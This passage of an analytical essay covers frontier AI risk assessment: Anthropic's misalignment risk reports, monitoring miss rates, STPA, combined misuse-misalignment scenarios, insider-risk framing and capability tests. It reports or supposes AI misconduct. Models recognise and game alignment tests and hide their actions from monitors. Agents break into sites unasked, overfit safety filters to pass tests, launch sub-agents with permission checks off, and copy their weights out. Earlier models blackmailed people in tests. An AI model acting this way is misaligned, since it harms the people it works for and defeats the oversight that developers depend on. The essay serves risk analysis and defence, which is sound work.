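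Anthropic simplified the structure of the argument. A model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, so the company assessed these separately. It used evidence from training and alignment tests to assess the chance of an attempt, and evidence about monitoring and security to assess the chance that an attempt would succeed. It dropped the two pathways through other organisations because Mythos Preview was available only to a small group of customers.

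Anthropic could no longer rely much on restricting what Mythos Preview could reach. The model did not have permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that it had the opportunity to carry out most of the actions in the remaining six pathways. The jump in capability also weakened the argument from experience, because the model was no longer as similar to Opus 4.6.

To look for harmful tendencies more systematically, Anthropic listed five ways in which training could produce them by accident:

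- direct misalignment: the training rewards a bad behaviour, and the model repeats it in similar situations;
- emergent misalignment: the training rewards a fairly minor bad behaviour, which generalises to different and possibly worse ones;
- pretraining misalignment: the model picks up a bad behaviour from the huge body of text it first learns from, and later training fails to suppress it;
- proxy misalignment: each training example looks harmless, but an unbalanced set of them leads the model to generalise badly;
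- deceptive alignment: the model reasons in a misaligned way that nobody can detect and deliberately produces harmless-looking output.

Direct and emergent misalignment should leave traces in the training tasks or data, so monitoring can find them, but the other three kinds might not leave such traces. Anthropic expected pretraining and proxy misalignment to be less severe because it saw no reason for them to produce coherent or secretive behaviour. However, it believed pretraining was the root cause of an earlier problem, in which Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests.

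The threat model also became narrower. In February, sabotage included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded both honest mistakes and intentional misuse. It still counted harm that a model caused as a side effect of a misaligned action. The narrower definition simplifies the argument, but honest mistakes then have to be addressed elsewhere. Anthropic had itself made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they were dangerous for this model, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

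### The August 2026 breakdown

Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its three threat models are misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts four, probably because the review separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones, as Anthropic did in February. The difference is in how the chapters are divided, and the report keeps all four of the company's thresholds.

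The misalignment chapter covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use. It starts by defining misalignment, in a passage Zvi reproduces, as a property of a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave). It must also influence the model's output, or plausibly be able to, but it does not have to be observable. Output that looks fine therefore cannot rule out misalignment.

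Anthropic defines the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It sets aside misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data, and misalignment that causes harm by some route other than the eight pathways. The company argues that both of these risks are low. What remains is misalignment that arises naturally and follows one of the eight pathways, which Anthropic divides into three kinds. For each kind, the calculation is:

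**risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears in a wide enough range of situations that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it is narrow enough that they could miss it.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
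|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have already seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate claim | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

Dividing the total this way is uncontroversial because the parts add up to the whole by definition. The argument is in the table's entries, many of which depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If that claim holds, Anthropic can treat a lack of warning signs as evidence that severe misalignment is absent. Anthropic accepts that several other claims would fail if this one were false.

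Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he disputes others, including that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. He argues that such misalignment, if it exists, has already got past Anthropic's tests, and he sees little reason to expect the safeguards to do better. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, since the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Though narrow in one sense, that context could include most of the model's real work.

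He also objects that Anthropic's staff listed eight pathways and then designed defences with those eight in mind, so the defences' success against the list is weaker evidence that they would stop dangers the staff did not foresee. He compares this to testing a model on its training examples. The objection is strong, and a better check would be to have outsiders write new pathways after the defences were in place and see how many the defences would stop.

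Anthropic concluded that its claims about the eight pathways supported a rating of "very low", but it gave an overall rating of "low". In a September document on later models, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to ai.rud.is, the main cause was a UK government test in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets on the internet, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published. Anthropic had become less sure that its argument would have revealed a hidden goal, though it had not found one.

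The overall rating also rose for a simpler reason, which is that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low rather than very low. As Zvi points out, the overall rating could not then be below "low", because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Slips like this are easier to spot in a formal breakdown, which is one of the better reasons for having one. But because the ratings are words rather than numbers, an outsider still cannot tell whether the estimated risk went up by a tenth or tenfold.

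### When the factors are not independent

Numbers make it easier to see how such a calculation can go wrong. Suppose an AI company is assessing an agent that writes code for its next model. The company puts the chance that the agent has a harmful tendency at 1%, the chance that it could act on the tendency at 20%, and the chance that nobody would notice in time at 10%. These figures are invented. The chance of serious harm is then

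0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000.

The 10% might come from an exercise in which staff planted bad changes in the code and reviewers missed one in ten. But the calculation needs a different number, which is how often reviewers would miss changes made by an agent that actually had a harmful tendency. An agent like that might also tend to conceal what it was doing. If the same tendency makes detection fail half the time, the result is

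0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000, which is five times larger. The company ran its exercise correctly and still got the wrong answer, because it measured how well reviewers catch ordinary bad code.

The 1% may have the same problem. Suppose the company initially thought there was a 5% chance of a harmful tendency, and the agent then passed an alignment test that exposes such tendencies 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance is (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95), or about 1%. But if an agent with a harmful tendency can usually recognise the test and behave well, so that the test exposes only 20% of such agents, the same result leaves a chance of about 4%. If detection also fails half the time, the chance of serious harm is about 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.004, or one in 250. A single mistaken assumption about concealment would therefore make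 the risk 20 times the original figure.

The August argument depends in this way on Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. So did the April argument, in which Anthropic assessed the chance of an attempt and the chance of success as separate pillars. It described the evidence for them as "often independent", but tests of covert capabilities contributed to both. If those tests were too easy, both pillars would look stronger than they were.

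As part of its case in August, Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30. But if all 30 happen where monitoring does not reach, it will catch none of them.

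Dependence can also make the risk smaller. The models that Anthropic's researchers deliberately made misaligned were mostly inconsistent and quick to confess, which suggests that a model with harmful tendencies might be easier to catch than a careful human saboteur. It is unclear whether this will remain true of more capable models. A developer could calculate the result twice, once with the miss rate it has measured and once with the rate it would expect from a model that conceals its actions. If the two results lead to different decisions, it should study concealment further before refining the other numbers.

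### Looking for failures in the organisation

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the organisation, which the three-factor calculation reduces to one number, the chance that nobody notices in time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA for systems such as spacecraft, where an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. She treats accidents as failures of control, in which a person or device that should have kept the system within safe limits did not.

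The invented AI company could apply it in four steps. Its analysts would first identify the loss they want to prevent, such as the company training its next model on code that an agent has corrupted. They would then draw a diagram of who controls what. Engineers give the agent tasks and permissions, a security team can suspend it, and managers set the security team's size. Each controller also needs feedback, such as alerts, logs or reports.

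Next, the analysts would ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four standard possibilities: the controller does not take the action when it is needed, takes it when doing so causes harm, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the security team might fail to suspend an agent that is corrupting code, suspend an agent halfway through a repair and leave the system worse off, suspend it a day late, or lift the suspension before anyone has found the cause.

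Finally, they would ask why each of these might happen. For example, the security team might believe that the company logs every agent, unaware that a group of engineers has been running agents under an old account that the logs don't cover. The engineers might not know that the account matters. In that case, nobody has broken a rule, and the agent may have no harmful tendency.

ai.rud.is' account of the August report describes a similar incident at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and deleted the others by mistake, but it has no monitoring record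 to confirm this.

If Anthropic is right, the deletion was an honest mistake, and the company's misalignment threat model excludes it. STPA lets analysts record the failure without first settling the agent's motive. They would list the outdated instructions, missing logs and skipped permission checks, all of which would also have helped an agent with a harmful aim. This seems an advantage in risk identification, because the evidence about motive is often the weakest part of the case.

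STPA can also represent circular causes, which a fishbone diagram cannot. If two companies each shorten their testing because the other has, analysts can draw both sets of managers and the competitive pressure between them. The diagram would then show that neither company controls the other's schedule. It may also show that no regulator controls either schedule, and that absence is itself a finding.

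But STPA produces no probabilities. A team might identify 60 ways for control to fail and be unable to tell which to address first. The diagram also goes out of date whenever somebody gives an agent a new permission, and it is awkward to draw when one model does the work, a second monitors it and a third reviews the code, since all three may share the same faults. The three-factor calculation is better for setting priorities and for showing which assumption the conclusion depends on. The company could use STPA to find out how monitoring might fail, then replace the 10% with a better-supported estimate.

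### Automated AI research as a separate risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both list automated AI research as a separate risk, although the research is not itself a harm. In February, Anthropic described two ways it could lead to harm. If people remain in control, a sudden acceleration of technical progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the AI systems doing the research have dangerous goals, they could cause catastrophic harm.

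The version with dangerous goals is a case of misalignment. The version under human control might be misuse, if the people in charge set out to seize power. It might also be neither, because a company could automate its research for ordinary commercial reasons, with models that behave as intended, and still produce new capabilities faster than anyone can work out how to handle them.

Suppose that safety testers need six months to learn how to assess each new generation of models, and that developers produce a generation every six months. The testers can keep up with the four generations produced in two years. If automated research doubles the pace of development, developers produce eight generations in that time, but the testers learn to assess only four. The testers fall behind even if no model misbehaves and no one asks for anything harmful. AI may well speed up the testers' work too, but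 developers should state in their risk assessments how much of the testing they expect AI to take over and who will check the results.

The EU Code treats automated AI research as a source of systemic risk rather than a risk in itself. This fits most cases better, since automated research mainly makes other risks arrive sooner or grow larger. It also makes sabotage a greater concern, because models that do more of a company's research have more opportunities to interfere with it. However, a shift in the balance of power does not clearly fit any of the Code's four specified risks, so an inventory needs a separate entry for it.

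The evidence on automated R&D is thinner than the evidence on sabotage. Anthropic gave the risk less than five pages in February, and argued mainly that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, did not think the argument adequately supported the rating of "very low". By August the rating was "low", which ai.rud.is describes as unchanged, although this does not match February's wording. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

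The remaining measures do not agree very well. Zvi reports that on a test of how far models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he estimates at about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2, since Anthropic may not have tried to give an internal research model a full range of general skills. If so, a developer could make a large advance in automated research with a model that looks unremarkable on the usual benchmarks.

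## Scenarios in which misuse and misalignment combine

Developers assessing misuse usually assume that the model either does what people ask or refuses, while those assessing misalignment usually assume that the people around the model are honest. Both assessments can be sound and still miss cases that combine misuse and misalignment. Some companies divide the subject this way. For example, xAI's framework organised its scenarios under two headings, malicious use and loss of control, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed it.

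### Attacks that nobody requested

Suppose a retailer that wants only a spreadsheet of a supplier's current prices asks an agent to collect them by Monday. The supplier's website blocks the agent. The agent can recognise a flaw in the site's login page, has a tool for running code and tends to treat getting past obstacles as part of the task, so it breaks in and copies the price list along with the supplier's customer records.

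This is misalignment, but most of what the developer knows about the danger comes from its misuse tests, which measured how well the model finds and exploits flaws. The misuse team may ignore the case because no criminal was involved and the model had no harmful request to refuse. The misalignment team may be looking for hidden goals, which this agent did not have. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face followed roughly this pattern, and models have also carried out attacks in simulations without being asked to.

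*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, divides cyber risk into uplift, where a model helps a human attacker, and autonomy, where the model carries out the whole attack. The autonomy scenario still has a malicious user. "Autonomy" describes who does the work, so a developer has to add a separate scenario in which no human wants the attack.

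### People who exploit a model's tendencies

Suppose a criminal knows that a company's agent reads incoming email and tends to take whatever access a task seems to need. The criminal sends a message disguised as a routine supplier query. The agent treats the query as part of its job, opens a folder it had no reason to open and replies with the contents. The theft depends on both the criminal's harmful aim and the agent's overreach.

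This criminal would seem nearly harmless under an attacker profile based on technical skill. The misalignment assessment may also underestimate the risk, because it probably measures how often the agent overreaches in ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in 1,000 tasks. A criminal who works out which circumstances cause it can recreate them every time. If the agent then overreaches in half of the attempts, the relevant rate is 500 in 1,000.

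Attackers can also exploit agents that collect their own tools. Liu and colleagues study what they call "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe shortcuts from its stored memories, or creates and reuses unsafe tools. They found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. They classify misevolution under uncontrolled AI research and development, which suggests that no attacker is involved, but an attacker who knows agents readily adopt tools could publish a useful one with a hidden function.

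### Internal models with few safeguards

AI companies often keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safety filters of the public versions, so that testers can see what the models can do. Staff also use new models before anyone else does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

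Suppose 40 employees can use a helpful-only model. One of them, or an intruder with a stolen password, asks it for help with a biological weapon, and it doesn't refuse. The misuse team may have assessed only the public version, which has filters, while the misalignment team assessed the internal version only for what the model might do on its own initiative. In that case, neither team assessed how someone could misuse the internal version.

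The danger grows if the model also overreaches. An employee may be allowed to give an agent tasks but not to open the store of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while the agent can open the store but has no reason to. If the agent follows the employee's instructions without checking whether the employee is entitled to give them, the employee can gain access to the weights through the agent. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it.

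Delaney and colleagues leave outside hackers out of their analysis unless the hackers work with an insider, because they think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one. That may be true of theft, but an intruder who has taken over an employee's account could question the helpful-only model without stealing it, and get answers that the public version would have refused to give.

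### Misbehaviour that weakens later protection

A developer asks a coding agent to improve the filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The agent raises the filter's score by fitting it to the test questions. The filter now blocks 95% of dangerous requests in the test, but only 80% of new ones. After the release, people make 1,000 dangerous requests, and 200 get through instead of the expected 50.

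This can happen even if the agent has no goal of helping anyone build a weapon. Delaney and colleagues list a closely related behaviour, writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work, among the warning signs that developers should report. A model that did have the goal of helping an attacker could weaken the filter deliberately, and would presumably hide it better. In both cases, the misaligned act comes seven months before the misuse. The misuse team is likely to accept the 95% figure without asking who wrote the filter's code.

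Bad training data can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1–5% of the examples in the data were misaligned. A hostile employee could plant such examples, a careless supplier could overlook them, or an earlier model could produce them while helping to generate the data. The developer would see the same dishonest model in all three cases and might not know whether to classify the risk as misuse or misalignment.

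### The same harms from different causes

Delaney and colleagues wrote their April 2026 guide while at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for companies that have to report on the risks of internal use under Californian, New York or EU rules. The guide covers two threats, misbehaving models and human insiders. Either could lead to sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse (such as work on a biological weapon or a large cyberattack) or theft of a model's weights. For each threat, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity.

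An engineer might steal a model's weights for a foreign government, or the model might send a copy of itself to an outside computer. Evidence about the engineer's motive comes from background checks and records of security violations, while evidence about the model's motive includes honeypots (experiments that offer an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave), past cheating on tests and inspection of its internal workings.

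The evidence about means also differs between the two causes. For insiders, the developer mainly needs to establish how much an internal model adds to what they could get from public ones. For a model acting alone, the developer needs to establish whether it could carry out a long plan and conceal its reasoning. The evidence about opportunity overlaps most, since access limits, activity logs and simulated break-ins matter for both.

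Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to fail first, because models keep improving. They think motive will probably matter most in the long run, since capable models with wide access will have both means and opportunity. Motive seems unlikely ever to be as strong a basis for trusting human insiders. According to the guide, even the best vetting cannot eliminate the risk, and foreign agents are difficult to catch.

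The guide requires separate arguments for insiders and for models. It allows that both may act at once, and it counts the model's help as part of an insider's means, but it includes no separate argument for the combined case. Other published threat models have similar gaps.

| Harm | Outside actor | Insider | Model acting alone | Mixture of person and misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Filled: OpenAI, EU Code | Partly filled: Delaney and colleagues | Partly filled: OpenAI, mainly as a danger to its own controls | Empty |
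| Biological attack | Filled: Anthropic, OpenAI, EU Code | Partly filled: Delaney and colleagues | Almost empty | Empty |
| Sabotage of AI research | Almost empty | Filled: Delaney and colleagues | Filled: Anthropic, Delaney and colleagues | Partly filled: Anthropic, on misalignment that somebody engineers |
| Stolen weights | Partly filled: EU Code, as a matter of security | Filled: Delaney and colleagues | Filled: Anthropic, Delaney and colleagues | Empty |

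The marks are rough, and companies may have studied a case with an empty cell but published nothing. A filled cell doesn't mean the developer has the problem under control. For example, Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 admission that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had yet achieved.

The category of biological attacks by a model acting alone is almost empty, because Delaney and colleagues list "direct catastrophic misuse" among the harms a model could cause by itself but describe it only as something people do. The scenario may be far-fetched, since a model would need somebody to do the laboratory work. A developer could still state in its inventory that it considers the scenario far-fetched, and what would change its mind.

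The last column has the most gaps. The hijacked email agent, the weakened filter and the employee who uses an agent's access all belong in that column.

### Misaligned models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that the US government should treat the models it uses as potential insiders. Their June memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They rely on the usual American definitions, under which an insider has authorised access and the harm counts whether or not the insider intends it. One of their examples is a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its network. An AI agent with the same passwords could cause the same harm by pursuing a goal of its own or by misreading an instruction.

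The insider analogy works best for access. A firewall does little to stop an employee or AI agent who is already behind it, and both may learn where the weak points are. Many of the same precautions therefore make sense for both, such as giving each only the access it needs, logging what it does and requiring a second approval for sensitive actions. The EU Code's security rules on insider threats already cover models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. American rules mostly refer to "a person", so existing insider programmes may not apply to models.

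Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This seems too strong, because developers can gather very different evidence about a model from what a background check gives an employer. A developer can offer copies of a model 10,000 staged chances to steal something, which no employer could do with a job applicant. The value of the results depends on how well the tests are staged, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in adversarial tests does not prove that a model will misbehave in real use.

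Most employees fear losing their jobs or going to prison, but there is little reason to expect such threats to deter a model. Dismissing a model is also less effective than dismissing an employee, because the next copy will probably have the same tendencies.

In combined scenarios, the most important difference between a human official and an AI agent may be how an attacker recruits them. A spy has to approach the official, who may report the attempt. An attacker who wants to manipulate a government's agent may be able to practise thousands of times on a public version of the same model without alerting the government.

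The analogy also leaves unclear how to treat mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues count carelessness as insider risk, as the American definitions do. Delaney and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes because a task is beyond its abilities. An agency that took its definition from the memorandum and its list of evidence from the guide would have nothing to report on ordinary mistakes.

### One template for both classes

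Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, developed a scheme called E-T-C (deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability) that describes misuse and misalignment risks in the same terms. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the earlier of two main editions, explains how analysts look for combinations of the three elements through which a threat could become real. From these they derive "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", or concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

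The current version is F1.5, according to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website. AI45Lab describes F1.5 as an incremental update, so the E-T-C scheme appears to carry over. The website lists four domains of risk, each with its own threat source:

- misuse, where the source is an external malicious actor;
- loss of control, where it is the model's tendency to undermine control;
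- accidents, where it is human error or a model's misjudgement;
- systemic risks, where it is a mismatch between the technology and society's institutions (a narrower meaning than in EU law).

The scheme has no trouble describing the combined scenarios.

| Scenario | Deployment environment | Threat source | Enabling capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen price list | Internet access, a tool for running code, no approval step | The model's tendency to get round obstacles | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
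| Hijacked email agent | An inbox that strangers can write to, access to company files | A criminal, together with the model's tendency to overreach | Acting on messages without supervision |
| Helpful-only model | No filters, access for 40 employees | An employee or intruder | Expert knowledge of biology |
| Weakened filter | An agent that edits safeguards without proper review | The model's tendency to satisfy tests, and later a person who wants a weapon | Software engineering, and later knowledge of biology |

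A big advantage of the scheme is that analysts must specify the environment every time, so they are less likely to overlook affordances, which many company frameworks omit. The scheme also covers honest mistakes, which Anthropic's misalignment threat model excludes.

The domains work less well than the template. The email agent and the weakened filter each have two threat sources, but AI45Lab gives each domain only one kind, so an analyst has to pick one domain or enter the scenario twice. The phrase "external malicious actors", read literally, also excludes the disloyal employee. The weakened filter consists of two events seven months apart, which an analyst can mention in a single row but not explain there. The simplest fix would be to allow several threat sources in one entry and to write out the order of events underneath.

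### Separate lists or a joint analysis

Developers usually treat misalignment separately from misuse. In METR's (2025) sample framework for a hypothetical developer, loss of control has its own entry alongside cyber offence, CBRN risks and harmful manipulation. This separation makes sense because police intelligence and uplift trials provide some evidence about attackers but very little about what a model does unprompted. The safeguards also differ, and responsibility is clearer when one team owns each risk.

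A merged assessment could also hide different trends in the two risks. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported, based on its monitoring platform, that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. Averaging the two would have shown modest progress and might have hidden the stagnation.

One reason to analyse misuse and misalignment together is that separate lists leave out the scenarios above. Another is that the two assessments often depend on the same safeguard. Suppose the misuse and misalignment teams each assume that the same log monitor stops 90% of harmful attempts. If an agent that maintains the monitor accidentally switches it off, both estimates become wrong at once. Ten times as many attempts succeed as either team expected, and neither team has a scenario that explains why.

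*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes risks along several dimensions instead of assigning each to a single class, then traces the pathways by which broad types of catastrophe could occur. This makes overlaps between classes easier to see, though a developer still has to decide who is responsible for each one.

The arguments for separation are mostly about measuring and managing risks, while those for joint analysis are mostly about finding them, so a developer can get much of the benefit of both. It could keep separate estimates, safeguards and teams, but bring the teams together to write scenarios and again when something important changes. Each combined scenario would then have one named owner, because when teams share responsibility, it is easy for none of them to take it.

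The joint review can be kept short by having each team check the other's written assumptions. Reviewing all 120 possible pairs of the 12 misuse and 10 misalignment scenarios would take longer, and most pairs would not be worth the time. The misuse team assumes that the filter works and that only trusted staff can use the helpful-only model, so the misalignment team should ask how a model's behaviour could make either assumption false. The misalignment team assumes that the training data are clean and that nobody is trying to provoke the agent, so the misuse team can ask who might benefit from tampering with the data or provoking the agent.

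## What controlled tests show about capability and behaviour

Misuse and misalignment teams check each other's assumptions, which are often claims about the model, such as that it can't complete an attack alone or wouldn't start one unasked. A developer can test these claims under controlled conditions and change its scenarios based on the results.

Suppose a scenario in which a water company is extorted depends on an agent taking over a corporate network. If the agent takes over a realistic test network, the team has reason to take the scenario seriously, even if nobody had thought it plausible. If the agent gets nowhere even when skilled testers give it good tools and a large budget, they can set the scenario aside for now. If it fails in five short attempts, the scenario remains undecided, although a busy team may be tempted to record a pass. Even when a scenario is set aside, cyber offence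 stays in every signatory's risk inventory under the EU Code.

Test results can go out of date quickly, so developers should record the model version, tools, budget and date of each test. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At that rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year.

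### Matching the attacker's skill

The Code requires testers to match the attacker's skill at elicitation, which takes enough attempts as well as expertise. If each attempt at an attack cost $170 in computing, the gang with $50,000 could afford almost 300. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the gang has about a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers who stop after ten attempts have only a 10% chance of seeing one, so they would probably report that the model can't carry out the attack.

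AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

Expert testers can also give a misleading impression when the scenario is about novices. A virologist notices when a model is wrong and knows what to ask next, while a novice may not, so experts may get much more out of the model than a novice would. Expert testing meets the Code's minimum and shows what the model can do, but a study has to recruit novices to measure how much the model helps them.

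The *Code of Practice* also requires "external validity", meaning that a test's results should be a usable guide to how the model behaves outside it. One way to show this is to document how the test environment differs from the real one. These differences matter a great deal in the tests below.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with complex laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters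 that block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few successes leave a wide range of possibilities. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. (The experts and forecasters they surveyed had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.)

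There were signs of a modest benefit from AI on individual tasks and steps. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

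The main result is inconclusive about the scenario in which a beginner uses a chatbot to make a known biological weapon. The pooled estimate comes closer to ruling out one version of that scenario, in which a mid-2025 model makes each laboratory task many times easier. But Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous process. These steps are obstacles for an attacker, but a model might help with them.

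The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave a more alarming summary of the evidence in December 2025, announcing in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model can help with individual procedures without enabling many people to complete a whole sequence. The randomised trial is better evidence of how much AI helps beginners because it has a comparison group, but it tested older models. Those models often made mistakes in the more technical work, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialist systems make significantly fewer. A developer with a late-2026 model should therefore not rule out the scenario until somebody repeats the trial with current systems.

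### Simulated company networks

Cyber testers can come closer to the real activity, because attacking a simulated network takes much the same skills as attacking a real one. AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Anterola and colleagues give six of ten for the same model, possibly from a later round of tests. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

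By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 could nearly complete the range, according to The Decoder. AISI had spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

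For the gang attacking the water company, the Zero Energy result is most relevant to the stage of reaching the control system, since it shows that a model can spread through a fairly well-protected network on its own. It is much less informative about the other stages. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences from a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards;
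- the network had automated protection but no security team watching it or responding;
- AISI had turned off one important Windows defence, which didn't work well in the simulation;
- a configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, though it says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. That possibility is enough to justify analysing the scenario. The simulation had no defenders, which made the attack easier, but many real organisations have weaker security than it did.

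Zero Energy does not estimate uplift, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A criminal group with good hackers might mainly save time and money, while an amateur might gain an ability they never had. The developer would have to run a separate trial to measure these effects.

The same skills matter even when nobody intends an attack. After its own tests placed Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability, OpenAI concluded that it needed to guard against both malicious people using the model and the model taking unauthorised action.

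### Experiments on persuasion

For harmful manipulation, researchers can measure part of the harm directly by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

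| Persuaders | Preparation | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
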